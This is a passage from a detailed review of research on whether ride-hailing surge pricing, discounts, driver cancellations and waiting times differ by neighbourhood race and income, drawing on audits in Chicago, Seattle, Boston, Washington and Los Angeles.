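The researchers suspect a shortage of drivers. An area with few requests, like the invented Southside, still surges if it has even fewer cars. Their evidence is indirect. Fares were higher where more crimes were recorded, with a correlation of 0.47 for pickups and 0.49 for drop-offs, and drivers in Atlanta, Johannesburg and Rio de Janeiro reportedly avoid areas they consider dangerous. One Chicago driver also told them that low-income areas surged after the platform offered bonuses for driving elsewhere.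 The driver's screenshot showed bonus zones beside Austin, a community area whose residents are 95% non-white. If a bonus in one district draws cars from the next, the next district has a shortage (the driver link) and its fares rise (the service link). But this is one driver's account, and the researchers had no data on drivers' positions.

The audits also could not measure demand, because Chicago's data list only completed rides. A tract with few trips may have few people who want rides or many who could not get a car. According to the University of Michigan, lower-income areas of Chicago requested five times fewer trips than higher-income ones in 2018 and 2019, but if that figure comes from the same records, it also leaves out people who could not get a car.

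Pandey and Caliskan also suggest that residents' destinations may raise their fares. Non-white and poor tracts have fewer restaurants, bars and other businesses, so their residents may have to travel to busy districts at busy times and pay the fares there. That would raise the average fare even if there were plenty of drivers near home. They end by suggesting the long-run loop, in which past prices may affect future demand, which in turn changes prices, and repeated rounds could spread the bias from fares to service. Their audit does not test this idea because they compared tracts over a single 11-month period and did not follow them over time.

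### Short trips, slow streets and rounded fares

Fares usually include a fixed charge, so a short trip costs more per mile than a long one. At RideAustin's standard rates, without any surge, a two-mile trip cost $2.74 a mile and a ten-mile trip $1.77. A neighbourhood whose residents take short rides will therefore look expensive per mile, and Pandey and Caliskan did not compare trips of the same length.

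Fares that Leccese collected for his study of the 2020 tax allow a rough check. They cover weekday trips from the areas he classed as Black or white, in the weeks before the tax rose. The table shows trips after 10 a.m. The mileage in the last column is an estimate, the average fare divided by the average fare per mile.

| From | To | Average fare | Fare per mile | Approximate miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
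| Black areas | the Loop | $16.40 | $2.28 | 7.2 |
| White areas | the Loop | $13.87 | $3.17 | 4.4 |
| Black areas | other job centres | $16.09 | $3.05 | 5.3 |
| White areas | other job centres | $11.88 | $4.44 | 2.7 |
| Black areas | elsewhere | $12.72 | $3.99 | 3.2 |
| White areas | elsewhere | $15.25 | $3.34 | 4.6 |

For each destination, fares per mile were higher from the area with the shorter trips. A single formula, $9.20 plus $1 a mile, comes within $1.60 of all six average fares, and the two averages that fit it worst include one from each group. Six averages can't rule out a modest surcharge on Black areas, but they show no sign of a large one.

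Over all these trips, including the morning ones, riders paid about $3.49 a mile for trips from Black areas and $4.04 for trips from white areas, the opposite of the pattern in Pandey and Caliskan's audit. The two studies cover different months, hours and boundaries, and they also weight neighbourhoods differently. An average over trips gives most weight to the busiest white neighbourhoods, where short rides are common, while Pandey and Caliskan count every tract once. Their measure is better for finding which places are expensive, and an average over trips is better for finding what the typical rider pays.

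Traffic is another possible cause, since fares also depend on duration. Trips to tracts with more non-white residents took longer per mile, and this effect (−0.31) was nearly as large as the effect on fares (−0.32). Pandey and Caliskan accept that duration may explain the higher fares. For pickups, the effect on duration was only −0.14 and not significant, so traffic explains less of the difference there.

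The city also rounds fares to the nearest $2.50. This shifts the recorded price per mile by up to 62 cents on a two-mile trip, but only 12 cents on a ten-mile trip. The errors mostly cancel out over thousands of varied trips, but not where many short trips cost the same minimum fare, because rounding then moves all of those fares in the same direction.

### What taxis cost on the same streets

Taxi fares can help test these explanations because metered fares don't include surge pricing. One Chicago company charged $3.25 to start and $2.25 a mile, so its short trips also cost more per mile. If short trips caused the racial difference in ride-hailing fares, taxi fares should show one too. Pandey and Caliskan analysed about 10 million taxi trips from the same months and found no significant link between fares per mile and the share of non-white or poor residents in the pickup or drop-off tract.

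This supports the idea that something in ride-hailing prices, such as surge, caused the difference. It is not conclusive, because people may use taxis for different journeys, and the taxi data covered only 820 tracts. The taxi records were also unreliable. More than 1,000 trips were recorded as costing over $1,000 a mile, and the researchers removed the abnormal fares with a statistical method.

Trips to tracts with more residents over 40 were cheaper per mile in both taxis and ride-hailing, with effects of 0.52 and 0.69 respectively. Taxi meters don't account for who lives at the destination, so much of the age effect probably comes from the length and speed of the trips.

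### Scarce drivers or pay for the trip back

A surcharge can also be an efficient way to compensate a driver who is likely to earn little after the drop-off. Under the spatial pricing formula, low expected earnings in a quiet area would make trips to it more expensive and trips from it cheaper, while a shortage of cars there would do the opposite.

Pandey and Caliskan found higher fares for both pickups and drop-offs in non-white and poor tracts, with a somewhat larger effect for drop-offs. Neither a shortage of drivers nor compensation for the trip back would produce this pattern alone. It could arise if drivers have poor prospects of finding another trip after the drop-off and the trips are slow or short, or if drivers are scarce at night and have poor prospects by day. The paper does not test whether the difference between pickups and drop-offs could be due to chance. Separating these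 explanations would require hourly data on drivers' pay and locations, which the city does not publish.

Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on neighbourhood demographics, according to Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026). Lyft is right that neighbourhood data can't show whether a Black rider pays more than a white rider on the same corner, but the study is about places, so neighbourhood data are appropriate. The companies' statements that race is not an input don't contradict the study either, because disparate impact can occur without race as an input.

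Pandey and Caliskan's omission of shared rides is a bigger gap. Passengers requested these rides mainly from the South and West Sides, which include some of Chicago's lower-income communities, according to *Can a New Tax on Uber and Lyft Rides in Chicago*, an article from the environmental group NRDC. The article cites a Reuters investigation which found that fares rose in 2019 for shared rides but not for single rides. Vice, reporting on the same investigation, says the increases reduced ridership. The audit therefore leaves out a cheaper option that poorer neighbourhoods used heavily, and the price rise that affected them most.

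### The same trip before and after a tax

Chicago's tax increase of January 2020 allows a better comparison, because Leccese could track the price of similar trips from week to week. He adjusted for distance, and his results held when he compared only trips between the same two community areas. Trip length is therefore a less likely explanation for his results than for differences in fares per mile.

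Prices rose by more in Black areas than in white ones for all three kinds of destination. The gap was smallest for morning trips to job centres (3 cents) and largest for morning trips to the Loop (44 cents). The larger gap is about 2.5% of what a trip from a Black area to the Loop had cost. Averaged over all destinations, riders from Black areas paid 98 cents more per trip after the tax, which Leccese estimates was 162% of the tax increase, and riders from white areas paid 81 cents more, or 106%. Leccese concludes that trips fell only in Black and Hispanic areas, but his estimates also show a 9% fall in morning trips from white areas to job centres.

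The results for income differ from those for race. Among areas with similar access to trains and cars, prices for trips to the Loop rose about 40 cents more for each extra $50,000 in median income. Price rises for other destinations showed no clear link with income. For each additional train station per square mile, the rise was about 29 cents smaller on trips to the Loop, but only 3 to 6 cents smaller on other trips. This fits Leccese's view that companies pass on more of a tax where riders have fewer alternatives.

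Studies of the tax can also reach opposite conclusions depending on which trips they compare. The tax rose by $2.28 on daytime downtown trips and by $0.53 on others. Downtown attracts nearly half of all ride-hailing trips in Chicago, according to *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion* (2022). If companies pass on exactly the amount of the tax, and half of the trips from a rich area go downtown but only a tenth of those from a poor area do, the average fare rises by $1.41 in the rich area and $0.71 in the poor one. A researcher who averages all trips can therefore find the largest increases in high-income areas, even if fares rise more for poorer riders on each kind of trip.

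A newer audit of Chicago does not show whether the disparity persists. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, trained a model on 81 million ride-hailing trips, most or all of them from 2023, and used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost with a ride-hailing company. The predicted fare was clearly below the taxi fare for about 15% of trips and clearly above it for less than 1%, so they found too little evidence to conclude that the platforms overcharge. They did not compare neighbourhoods. The model's typical error was $5.35, more than ten times the largest racial gap in Leccese's price increases, so a gap of that size would be hard to detect on a single trip.

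### Many quotes for one route

Chicago's records average out any differences in fares between customers on the same street. In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports looked for those differences with 174 volunteers on 30 routes in 17 states, 15 for Uber and 15 for Lyft. The volunteers took screenshots of the price, generally within six minutes of one another.

On every route, the quotes fell into at least two groups, 5% or more apart. The median gap between the lowest and highest groups was 42.4%. On one Lyft route across Kansas City, 55 volunteers were quoted 29 different prices. About half were quoted roughly $40, seven were quoted less than $31, and the highest quotes were around $65.

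Consumer Reports first published a median gap of 49.8%. Uber then matched the anonymised data to its own records, identified the volunteers, and pointed out three mistakes, including one volunteer's use of prices for advance bookings instead of immediate trips. Consumer Reports removed the faulty quotes. One volunteer's five prices could move the median by seven points, so it is sensitive to extreme quotes.

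Much of the gap in fares came from discounts. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers recorded an Uber price in the same minute. Before discounts, their fares ranged from roughly $55 to $60, a spread of about 9%. After discounts, they ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, or 38%. On a Lyft route in Atlanta, 37 volunteers saw starting fares of either about $12.93 or $14.99, but final prices from $2.28 to $14.99.

In its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), Uber argues that Consumer Reports compared different trips, priced at different moments. A screenshot's timestamp is accurate only to the minute, while prices can change within seconds, and the app holds a quote for a while. Uber also says that more than 80% of the pre-discount fares in the data it received were within 5% of the median. This is compatible with the Consumer Reports figure, which compares the highest and lowest fares after discounts.

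The two tight groups of starting fares in Atlanta could mean that Lyft charged two kinds of customer differently, or that the price changed once during that minute. Screenshots can't show which happened. Lyft also says that dozens of people checking one route may have raised its price, which is plausible because Lyft's algorithm counts such checks as demand. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited both companies' pricing, told Consumer Reports that so few people were unlikely to have so large an effect.

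Neither explanation covers the discounts, which both companies admit they base on personal data. Mark Tremblay, an economist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found in an analysis for Consumer Reports that the share of Lyft rides with an advertised discount rose from 1.9% in 2023 to 21% in 2025, and the share of Uber rides from 8.5% to about 12%. In the test, about one advertised discount in eight led to roughly the price that others saw without any offer, though Uber says that some of these were only comparisons with past fares.

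The investigation does not show whether quotes varied by race or income, because Consumer Reports did not compare them by either. Consumer Reports also says that its volunteers did not represent the US population. The volunteers all priced the same routes, so the test did not measure gaps between neighbourhoods. A pattern is still worth looking for, because Lyft states in its privacy policy that it may infer a rider's gender from a first name, and one of its patents describes a score for willingness to pay. But a patent does not show that a company uses the method, and Uber says that it uses no protected characteristics in promotions. Consumer Reports also mentions research showing that Uber charged more for trips to and from more expensive hotels, which suggests that richer customers sometimes pay more.

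Discounts could strengthen or weaken the long-run loop. Both companies send offers to lapsed riders, so a district where bad service has driven many riders away might receive more offers, and cheaper rides might bring some of those riders back. But a platform that aims its offers at people who are likely to accept them might pass over riders who could not get a car the last few times they tried. Neither company gave Consumer Reports a full list of the factors that determine who gets an offer.

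### How much of the fare reaches the driver

Whether higher fares bring more cars to a neighbourhood depends on how much of the increase drivers receive. Consumer Reports matched riders with drivers from a union in Portland, Oregon, and compared their receipts. Excluding government fees, Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. Uber puts its share at around 20%, mainly because it leaves out insurance, which took 31% of the average fare in California and 14% in Colorado in December 2025. Uber also objects that the riders and drivers were standing together, so drivers earned almost nothing for reaching the pickup. However insurance is counted, drivers don't receive the part of the fare that pays for it, so that part gives them no reason to go to a neighbourhood.

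Long-term evidence comes from Britain, where drivers can demand copies of the data a company holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed the records of 258 Uber drivers, covering 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Until early 2023 Uber kept a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. It then began setting the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

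In the following year, passengers paid more and Uber's median share rose, with its share of some trips as high as 50%. Most drivers earned less per hour, although a few earned more, and drivers spent more time waiting for work. Particle.news' *Study Finds Uber Dynamic Pricing Cuts Drivers' Pay Despite Higher Fares*, a news summary, reports that average hourly pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 and that Uber's average share after the change was 29%.

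Uber disputes the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The 258 drivers volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns on their behalf, so they may not be typical. The study also compares periods before and after the change without a comparison group of unaffected drivers, so other events in 2023, such as more drivers joining, could account for part of the drop in pay. The evidence on how each fare was split is stronger, because it comes from Uber's own records and the split previously followed a fixed rule.

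Uber took its largest share of the fare on the most expensive trips, according to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse*. In an extreme case, if Uber kept 25% of a £10 fare and 50% of a £20 fare, the passenger would pay twice as much for the second trip, but the driver's pay would rise by only a third, from £7.50 to £10. In the two-area model, with the same rider and driver responses as before, surge would then disadvantage the area with fewer cars. Expensive trips are often long ones, though, so the finding does not show how Uber divides a surge between itself and the driver on a trip of a given length. It does weaken the argument that a high fare to a quiet district simply pays the driver for the empty trip back.

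Binns and colleagues did not compare trips by neighbourhood or by riders' race or income. They deliberately chose measures that drivers cared about over standard tests of fairness between groups. The nearest evidence on race concerns drivers, not riders. Liu and colleagues analysed a 2021 survey of Chicago drivers in which Asian drivers reported the lowest hourly earnings, with a median of $12–13. The survey relied on self-reported earnings and could not show why Asian drivers earned less.

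In the British study, Binns and colleagues list the probability that a driver or passenger will cancel among the inputs to Uber's prices and pay, which suggests how discrimination could enter a fare. If drivers cancel more often on riders in some neighbourhoods, the algorithm could learn a different price for those neighbourhoods without any information about their residents.

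## Measurements of waiting times, cancellations and coverage

Riders in a neighbourhood can pay ordinary fares and still wait much longer for a car, as in the Southside example. Waits are harder to study than fares because Chicago's trip records leave them out, and because a long wait can have two causes. There may be few idle cars nearby, which affects everyone who requests a ride there, or drivers may turn down or cancel on particular riders, so that two people on the same corner wait different lengths of time. Researchers study the first cause by collecting the waits that the apps quote across a city. They study the second by sending out riders who differ in race, or in the name on their account, and comparing their waits and cancellations.

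### Quoted waits in four cities

Ride-hailing apps show an estimated wait for a chosen pickup point, and a computer program can collect these estimates for hundreds of places every few minutes without ordering a car. The Washington Post's *Uber seems to offer better service in areas with more white people* (2016) used this method in Washington, DC. *Transportation network company wait times in Greater Seattle* (Hughes and MacKenzie, 2016) studied Seattle, and *Spatial disparities of Uber accessibility* (Wang and Mu, 2017) studied Atlanta. For Chicago, the main source is *Is Ridehailing Equitably Available Across Chicago?* from the Center for Neighborhood Technology, a non-profit research group.

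| City | Quotes collected | Adjusted for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington (The Washington Post) | UberX at 276 points, every three minutes for four weeks in February and March 2016 | Income, poverty, population density | Longer waits where more residents are people of colour |
| Seattle (Hughes and MacKenzie) | UberX, nearly 1 million quotes over two months in summer 2015 | Population and job density | Shorter waits in poorer areas; no racial gap on average |
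| Atlanta (Wang and Mu) | UberX and the premium UberBLACK | Other social and economic factors | No significant link with wealth or race |
| Chicago (Center for Neighborhood Technology) | Uber and Lyft, nine days in February 2019 | Poverty, in one comparison | Longer waits for Black and Hispanic residents |

In Washington, the average quoted wait was almost seven minutes in neighbourhoods such as Congress Heights and Washington Highlands, and just over four minutes in Dupont Circle, Logan Circle and Georgetown. Fares surged 43% of the time in the three neighbourhoods with shorter waits but seldom in those with longer waits, which follow the Southside pattern of few requests, few cars and a standard fare. At 32 cents a minute, the value of riders' time estimated from Lyft's experiments, the longer wait is equivalent to a little under a dollar per trip for a rider in Congress Heights.

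If pickup times in Washington depend on the number of idle cars as Castillo and Weyl's curve for Manhattan implies, the slow areas, where waits were about 1.65 times as long, had roughly an eighth to just over a third as many idle cars per square kilometre.

The Post suggested that the long-run loop could arise because people who often wait too long may stop using the service. It had no data on requests, so it could not test this. Because a few extra minutes barely affect same-day requests, any large loss of demand in Congress Heights would have to come from residents giving up on the app over months.

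In Seattle, by contrast, each extra $10,000 of average neighbourhood income went with a 2.3% longer expected wait, according to the University of Washington's *Uber service faster in low-income Seattle neighborhoods, initial study finds* (2016). Riders in a neighbourhood with an average income $50,000 higher would wait about 12% longer, which adds roughly half a minute to a four-minute wait. Areas with more minority residents had longer waits at some times of day and shorter ones at others, and these differences nearly cancelled out.

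### Why the cities disagree

The adjustment for density probably matters most. Cars gather where trips are frequent, and the Post adjusted for how many people live in a tract but not for how many work or go out there. Many of its mostly white tracts with short waits contained colleges, bars and restaurants. In Edgewood, 75% of residents are people of colour, yet the average wait was 292 seconds, among the shortest quarter in the city. Edgewood has apartments, restaurants and bars, and two universities nearby. Hughes and MacKenzie adjusted for jobs as well as residents, and Wang and Mu found shorter waits where people and roads were dense. Part of Washington's racial gap in waiting times may therefore reflect differences in commercial activity.

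In Chicago the Center combined quotes with census data to estimate how long residents of each race would wait for a car at home, without adjusting for density. The estimates show who waits longer but not why. Adjusted figures are better for detecting whether drivers or platforms avoid places because of who lives there, but unadjusted figures are more relevant to the long-run feedback loop, because people who wait too long may leave the app whatever the cause of the wait.

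Chicago's waits were shortest on the North Side and along the rail line to O'Hare airport, and much longer on the Far South Side. Where drivers live does not explain this, since relatively many live on the South Side and in the southern suburbs. They evidently travel elsewhere to work, as the theory predicts when hourly earnings are higher in dense districts. Black and Hispanic households with incomes above twice the poverty line were still at a disadvantage, so poverty does not account for all of it.

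*Equity and Smart Mobility*, the same organisation's study of ten cities by Young, Irvin and Shankar, found that Black residents of central cities waited longer than others at all hours. The gap was 22% in the early morning and 17% in the morning rush, when people are most likely to leave from home. Outside the central cities, white residents waited longer on average. Phoenix showed little difference by race, and Chicago had the largest racial gaps of the ten. Averages over a whole day or metropolitan area can therefore hide a gap that affects commuters every morning.

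### Counting the idle cars

Quoted waits are an indirect measure of where cars are. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On Ridesharing Competition and Accessibility*, counted cars directly in San Francisco and New York. In 2016 and 2017, a customer's Uber or Lyft app received the positions of the eight nearest available cars every five seconds. The researchers wrote a program that imitated many customers spread across each city, close enough together that their sets of eight cars overlapped. They counted a pickup whenever a car disappeared from the map. Some of those drivers had only logged off, so the count is an upper limit. In New York, the results matched pickup locations that the companies had given to the city's taxi regulator.

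Idle cars concentrated in the centre of both cities. After adjusting for population, transport and other features, Jiang and colleagues found only small effects of race and income. In San Francisco, each additional 100 white residents in a census block group, an area smaller than a tract, was associated with 0.05 more idle Uber cars at any moment. In New York, each additional $10,000 in median income was associated with 0.07 more. Each additional off-street parking lot was associated with 0.2 more idle Uber cars in San Francisco and 0.55 more in New York. Parking lots probably mark busy commercial streets, which again suggests that activity attracts cars more than residents do.

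In New York, quoted waits were slightly longer in block groups with more white residents, with the other features held constant. But the program covered only the western Bronx and the north-western parts of Brooklyn and Queens, so it missed many of the outlying districts where a shortage would be most likely.

These place-based studies measure service, but they cannot show whether cars are scarce because drivers avoid the residents. The Post cites drivers who admitted on online forums to going offline to avoid requests from particular areas, but it could not determine how common this was.

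### The same corner, different riders

In *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2016) compared how drivers treat different riders in the same places. In August and September 2015, Black and white students at the University of Washington followed seven set routes around Seattle on weekday evenings. They carried identical phones and took turns ordering from UberX, Lyft and Flywheel, an app for ordinary taxis. They took screenshots just before each request, when a driver accepted, when the car arrived and at the drop-off.

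Black and white students saw similar estimated waits before ordering, so the number of cars nearby does not explain the gap in their actual waits on UberX. After a driver accepted, an UberX car took an average of 316 seconds to reach a Black student and 240 seconds to reach a white one. Adjusted for location and estimated wait, Black students' waits were 29–35% longer. On Lyft, both groups waited an average of 284 seconds. Drivers on both services took 16–28% longer to accept a Black student's request, but acceptance took only about 25 seconds on average, so this added only a few seconds.

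UberX and Lyft may have differed because their drivers saw the rider's details at different times. A Lyft driver saw the rider's name and photo with the request and could decline it, and the request then passed quickly to another driver. An UberX driver saw the name only after accepting. An UberX driver who wanted to avoid Black riders had to accept and then cancel, and by then the next available car might have been further away. Ge and colleagues regard this as one possible explanation. Another is that UberX drivers, who had no photo, took longer to spot a Black passenger they did not expect. The data could not show which explanation was right, because the researchers had not told the Seattle students clearly how to record cancellations.

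In the Seattle screenshots, Lyft quoted an average wait of 3.0 minutes, but its cars took 4.7 minutes to arrive after a driver accepted. UberX quoted 4.1 minutes and took 4.6. If the error is larger where drivers cancel more, maps based on quotes understate the gaps in waiting times between neighbourhoods.

In Boston, between November 2015 and March 2016, Ge and colleagues had each student use two accounts on each service, one under a name that sounded African American and one under a name that sounded white, so that differences between students would not affect the comparison. Each student could plausibly pass as Black or white. Together the students made 911 requests.

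| UberX cancellations by drivers | African American-sounding name | White-sounding name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All riders | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| Men | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Women | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Some drivers accepted a trip and then stayed where they were or drove away, apparently hoping that the rider would cancel. The students gave up after 20 minutes and recorded a driver cancellation. On Lyft, cancellations did not differ significantly by name, as one would expect if drivers who objected to a name had already declined the trip.

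These rates come from few cancellations, about 23 for one kind of name and 11 for the other if students divided roughly 450 UberX requests evenly between the two. The researchers had to stop early because Uber closed accounts that used the invented names. The result still held after they adjusted for the pickup area and for each student.

Riders' names did not lengthen waits in Boston. Ge and colleagues suggest this was because the city had more drivers close by. However, they excluded 46 trips with an earlier cancellation from the comparison, so they may have left out the delays that cancellations caused.

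### A cancellation where cars are few

The extra cancellations in Boston came mostly from thinly populated areas. There, the cancellation rate for men with African American-sounding names was more than three times the rate for men with white-sounding names, a difference of 15.7 percentage points. Elsewhere the name made no difference. Ge and colleagues suggest that some drivers may choose to work in thinly populated areas to meet fewer Black passengers.

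Cancellations also do the most harm in areas with few idle cars. If idle cars stand at random points, as in Castillo and Weyl's formula, the second-nearest car is on average one and a half times as far away as the nearest. With four idle cars per square kilometre, a rider whose nearest driver cancels gets a car 375 metres away instead of 250. With one idle car per square kilometre, the replacement is 750 metres away instead of 500, so the extra distance is twice as long. The rider also loses the minutes before the first driver cancelled.

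A Black rider can therefore wait longer both because few drivers are nearby and because drivers cancel more often, and neither kind of study measures the combined delay. Maps of quoted waits leave out cancellations, and the audits compare riders at the same spot, so they miss differences between neighbourhoods. The audits also cannot detect drivers who discriminate by avoiding a neighbourhood entirely, a possibility that Ge and colleagues list but did not test.

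### Apps against taxis in Los Angeles

Unequal treatment by ride-hailing drivers may still be an improvement on taxis. In Seattle, the students also hailed 36 taxis from the kerb downtown. The first empty taxi stopped for white students nearly 60% of the time and for Black students less than 20% of the time.

Brown's larger comparison in Los Angeles, summarised in Transfers Magazine's *The Equalizer*, used 18 students of similar age, dress and rider rating. Between October and December 2017 they ordered more than 1,700 Uber, Lyft and telephone taxi trips from two places on a light-rail line.

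| | Lyft | Uber | Taxi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra wait for Black riders compared with white riders | 1 min 4 s | 52 s | 10 min 30 s |
| Extra chance that the driver cancelled | 4 points | 4 points | 11 points |

Waits averaged 5.6 minutes on the two apps and 24.3 minutes for taxis. Nearly a fifth of taxi orders produced no ride, compared with four of the 1,271 requests on the apps. The apps rarely failed because they immediately assigned another driver after a cancellation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ride-hailing apps mitigate impact of racial discrimination* found in a simulation of Chicago that the same reassignment kept racial gaps in waits small.

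The gap of about a minute recurs on every trip, but it is small compared with the gap in taxi service. Both pickup points in the audit were central, where a replacement car was probably never far away, so the audit provides little evidence about the outlying areas where Boston's cancellations were concentrated.

### Who gets any service at all

Coverage is a cruder measure of service than waiting time. Brown also analysed all of the more than 6.3 million Lyft trips taken in Los Angeles County from September to November 2016. Lyft served census tracts that are home to 99.8% of the county's population. After adjusting for neighbourhood characteristics, Brown found no sign that Lyft provided less service to poor areas or to areas with a particular racial majority. People in low-income and mostly Black neighbourhoods took more trips per person. People in mostly Asian and mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods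 took fewer, perhaps because fewer of them had smartphones or bank accounts.

Car ownership was the best predictor of use. A 10% increase in the share of households without a car was associated with 7% more Lyft trips per user. As in the two-area model, a high trip count is therefore weak evidence of good service where people have few alternatives.

Individual drivers serve a much smaller area than the whole fleet. In San Francisco, Jiang and colleagues tracked Lyft cars and taxis by their identification numbers. Among vehicles seen for at least 30 days, a typical Lyft car visited 261 of the city's 580 block groups, and a typical taxi 503. The Lyft fleet may still reach every area, but only if some drivers choose to work in the quieter ones.

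Borowski, Soria and colleagues (2022), in *Does ridesourcing respond to unplanned rail disruptions?*, matched 28 unannounced rail stoppages in Chicago between November 2018 and October 2019 with ride-hailing trips near the stations. During the stoppages, trips rose more in community areas with more white residents and in the affluent north of the city. The paper also cites a study of subway disruptions in Toronto that found fewer shifts to ride-hailing in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. In both cities, stranded passengers in poorer areas may have found no car, or found one and decided that they could not afford it, and records of completed trips cannot distinguish between these explanations.

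There is a clear gap in coverage for riders who need wheelchair-accessible cars. In California, half of all requests for these cars went unfilled, according to SFCTA's *TNCs 2020* (2023), a study of the companies' reports by San Francisco's county transport authority.

### Have the gaps grown?

If the loop gain were above 1, gaps between neighbourhoods would widen from year to year. None of the studies above, most of them from 2015 to 2019, followed waits in the same neighbourhoods for several years. The closest to a repeated measurement comes from Seattle. Hughes and MacKenzie found longer waits at night in areas with more minority residents, according to Borowski and colleagues, and Young and colleagues later found that Seattle's largest racial difference was also at night. The gap seems to have persisted, but the two studies measured it differently, so they don't show whether it grew.

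Trip records cover several years, and in New York they show use spreading outwards as the companies grew. In 2014, 22% of UberX pickups were outside Manhattan and the airports, compared with 6% for yellow taxis, according to Meyer (2015), in *Uber-Positive*, a brief from a think tank that favoured the service. UConn Today's *NYC Ridesharing Study Has Implications for Policymakers* describes research on 2014 to 2017, when the city's annual for-hire trips rose by 46%, or 82 million. Ride-hailing trips from the outer boroughs grew to 56% of the market, with strong growth in neighbourhoods where many households are poor and have no car. *Evidence of Ridesourcing Increasingly Being Used for Commuting* reports a similar shift between 2015 and 2018.

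The percentages for 2014 and 2017 cover different companies and areas, but they clearly show that Manhattan's share of trips fell, whereas a runaway loop would have kept raising it. This is the best evidence against a loop gain above 1 in a large city. However, it comes from years when companies were adding drivers and new users everywhere, and the two-area model suggests that such growth hides or weakens the loop. The records also show only use, not waiting times, so people in the Bronx may have taken many more trips and still waited longer than people in Manhattan.

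Chicago's records for later years give a less favourable picture, though of drivers' earnings rather than waits. Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, used trips from 2018 to 2023. Passengers' payments per hour of driving rose steeply in early 2021, peaked in August and later declined. The gap between trips in the centre or at the airports and trips in outlying regions widened over the period.

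The records do not identify drivers, so Dang and colleagues reconstructed plausible working days by linking each trip to another that began within 15 minutes of its end and within a mile of its drop-off point, up to eight hours or 25 trips. They did this for one week in August 2019 and one in August 2023, then sorted the hypothetical drivers into groups with similar patterns. In 2023 a new group appeared on the South Side, with earnings as low as $12.74 an hour before the platform took its share.

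If real drivers earn so little there, they have good reason to work elsewhere, and the driver link would then widen a gap over time. But the evidence for a widening gap has two weaknesses. The researchers counted everything the passenger paid as earnings. If that total includes Chicago's ride-hailing tax, the 2020 increase, which was largest for downtown trips, would have widened the measured gap without changing drivers' pay. They also assumed that drivers in every neighbourhood waited 15 minutes before each trip. Drivers in districts with few trips probably wait longer, so the real gap in hourly earnings could be larger than the estimate.

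None of this evidence tests the long-run loop directly. A direct test would have to show that longer waits in a neighbourhood led to fewer requests there in later months, and that the platform or its drivers then sent fewer cars. The New York and Chicago studies measure the combined results of all four links and cannot separate them from the effects of fleet growth, the pandemic or changes in who lives where. The Center for Neighborhood Technology thinks long waits probably hold down demand on Chicago's South Side and so reduce the number of drivers, but it measured only the waits.

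### What public records leave out

The trip records that cities publish list only completed trips, so they leave out demand that did not result in a ride. Wang, Noland and Huang (2024), in *Disparities in ridehailing travel times for accessing non-work destinations*, calculated average travel times to clinics, restaurants and grocery shops for each Chicago tract, but only from rides that took place. New York's early records were even less detailed, locating trips only by taxi zone and giving no prices, according to Smart Cities Dive.

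Since 2019, New York's files for the largest ride-hailing companies have recorded the request time, start time, fare and driver's pay for each completed trip. UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (2023) used these files to study fares and pay. Researchers could also use them to track waits by neighbourhood over several years.

Even so, average waits for completed trips can make bad service look good. Suppose ten people request cars in a district, and five would wait 5 minutes and five would wait 15, for an average of 10 minutes. If four of the five with long waits cancel, the six completed trips have an average wait of 6.7 minutes. If the shortage gets worse and the fifth person also cancels, the recorded average drops to 5 minutes, and service appears to have improved.

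Data on unfilled requests would correct much of this error, and California requires companies to report it. SFCTA's *General Characteristics*, which covers September 2019 to August 2020, found Lyft's data too unreliable to use. Lyft reported that it completed every request, with no cancellations by riders or drivers, in half of the ZIP codes where it provided trips. Those ZIP codes had more than 26 million requests, including 4.2 million in Sacramento County. Uber reported perfect completion in only a handful of ZIP codes, each with few requests. Lyft's total number of completed trips was 61 million in one of its reports and 111 million in another. Some inconsistencies were smaller in the 2021 reports, but the SFCTA could check less because the published versions had more redactions.

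The trip files also omit the positions of idle cars, so a researcher cannot tell whether a district with few requests is short of cars. Jiang and colleagues showed that outsiders could once collect these positions through the apps, but they collected only a few weeks of data in each city.

Data on requests and car positions miss people who have stopped opening the app. Brown recommends that cities also track users per resident, which would reveal a falling share of users even if the remaining ones rode more often. The Lyft data from Los Angeles identified each rider by number, so a researcher could see who stopped riding, but the data covered only three months of completed trips.

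## City-scale simulations and estimated market models

A direct test of the long-run feedback loop would need years of matched records on waits, requests and car positions, which nobody outside the platforms has. Researchers can instead model several links in the loop together. Some use agent-based simulations, programs in which thousands of individual riders and drivers follow set rules. Others build a model of the whole market, estimate its unknown quantities from a platform's records, and calculate what would happen under a different pricing rule. With both methods, the results depend on which quantities respond to one another and which ones the researchers hold fixed.

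### Chicago with biased drivers and without

In the Boston audit, drivers cancelled about twice as often on riders with African American-sounding names, yet those riders waited no longer on average. In *Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination*, Cobb, Mohan and colleagues (2024) simulated ride-hailing in Chicago to find out why. They could remove the biased drivers from the simulation, which an auditor can't do in a real city, and see what gap remained.

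*Equity Effects of Rare Events on Transportation Network Company and Transit Riders* (2023), a preliminary report by the same team, Nock, Harper and colleagues, describes the method. The simulation turns each trip in one day of the city's records into a customer, who appears at a random intersection in the recorded community area. Every eight seconds, it matches customers with free drivers within 5 kilometres, or within 10 if there are none closer. If free drivers become too scarce, it adds more at random intersections across the city. A driver without a customer heads for the nearest of the five community areas with the most pickups at that hour, and goes offline after reaching an earnings target or earning little for a long time. The team set the number of drivers so that 95% of customers got a car within 20 minutes.

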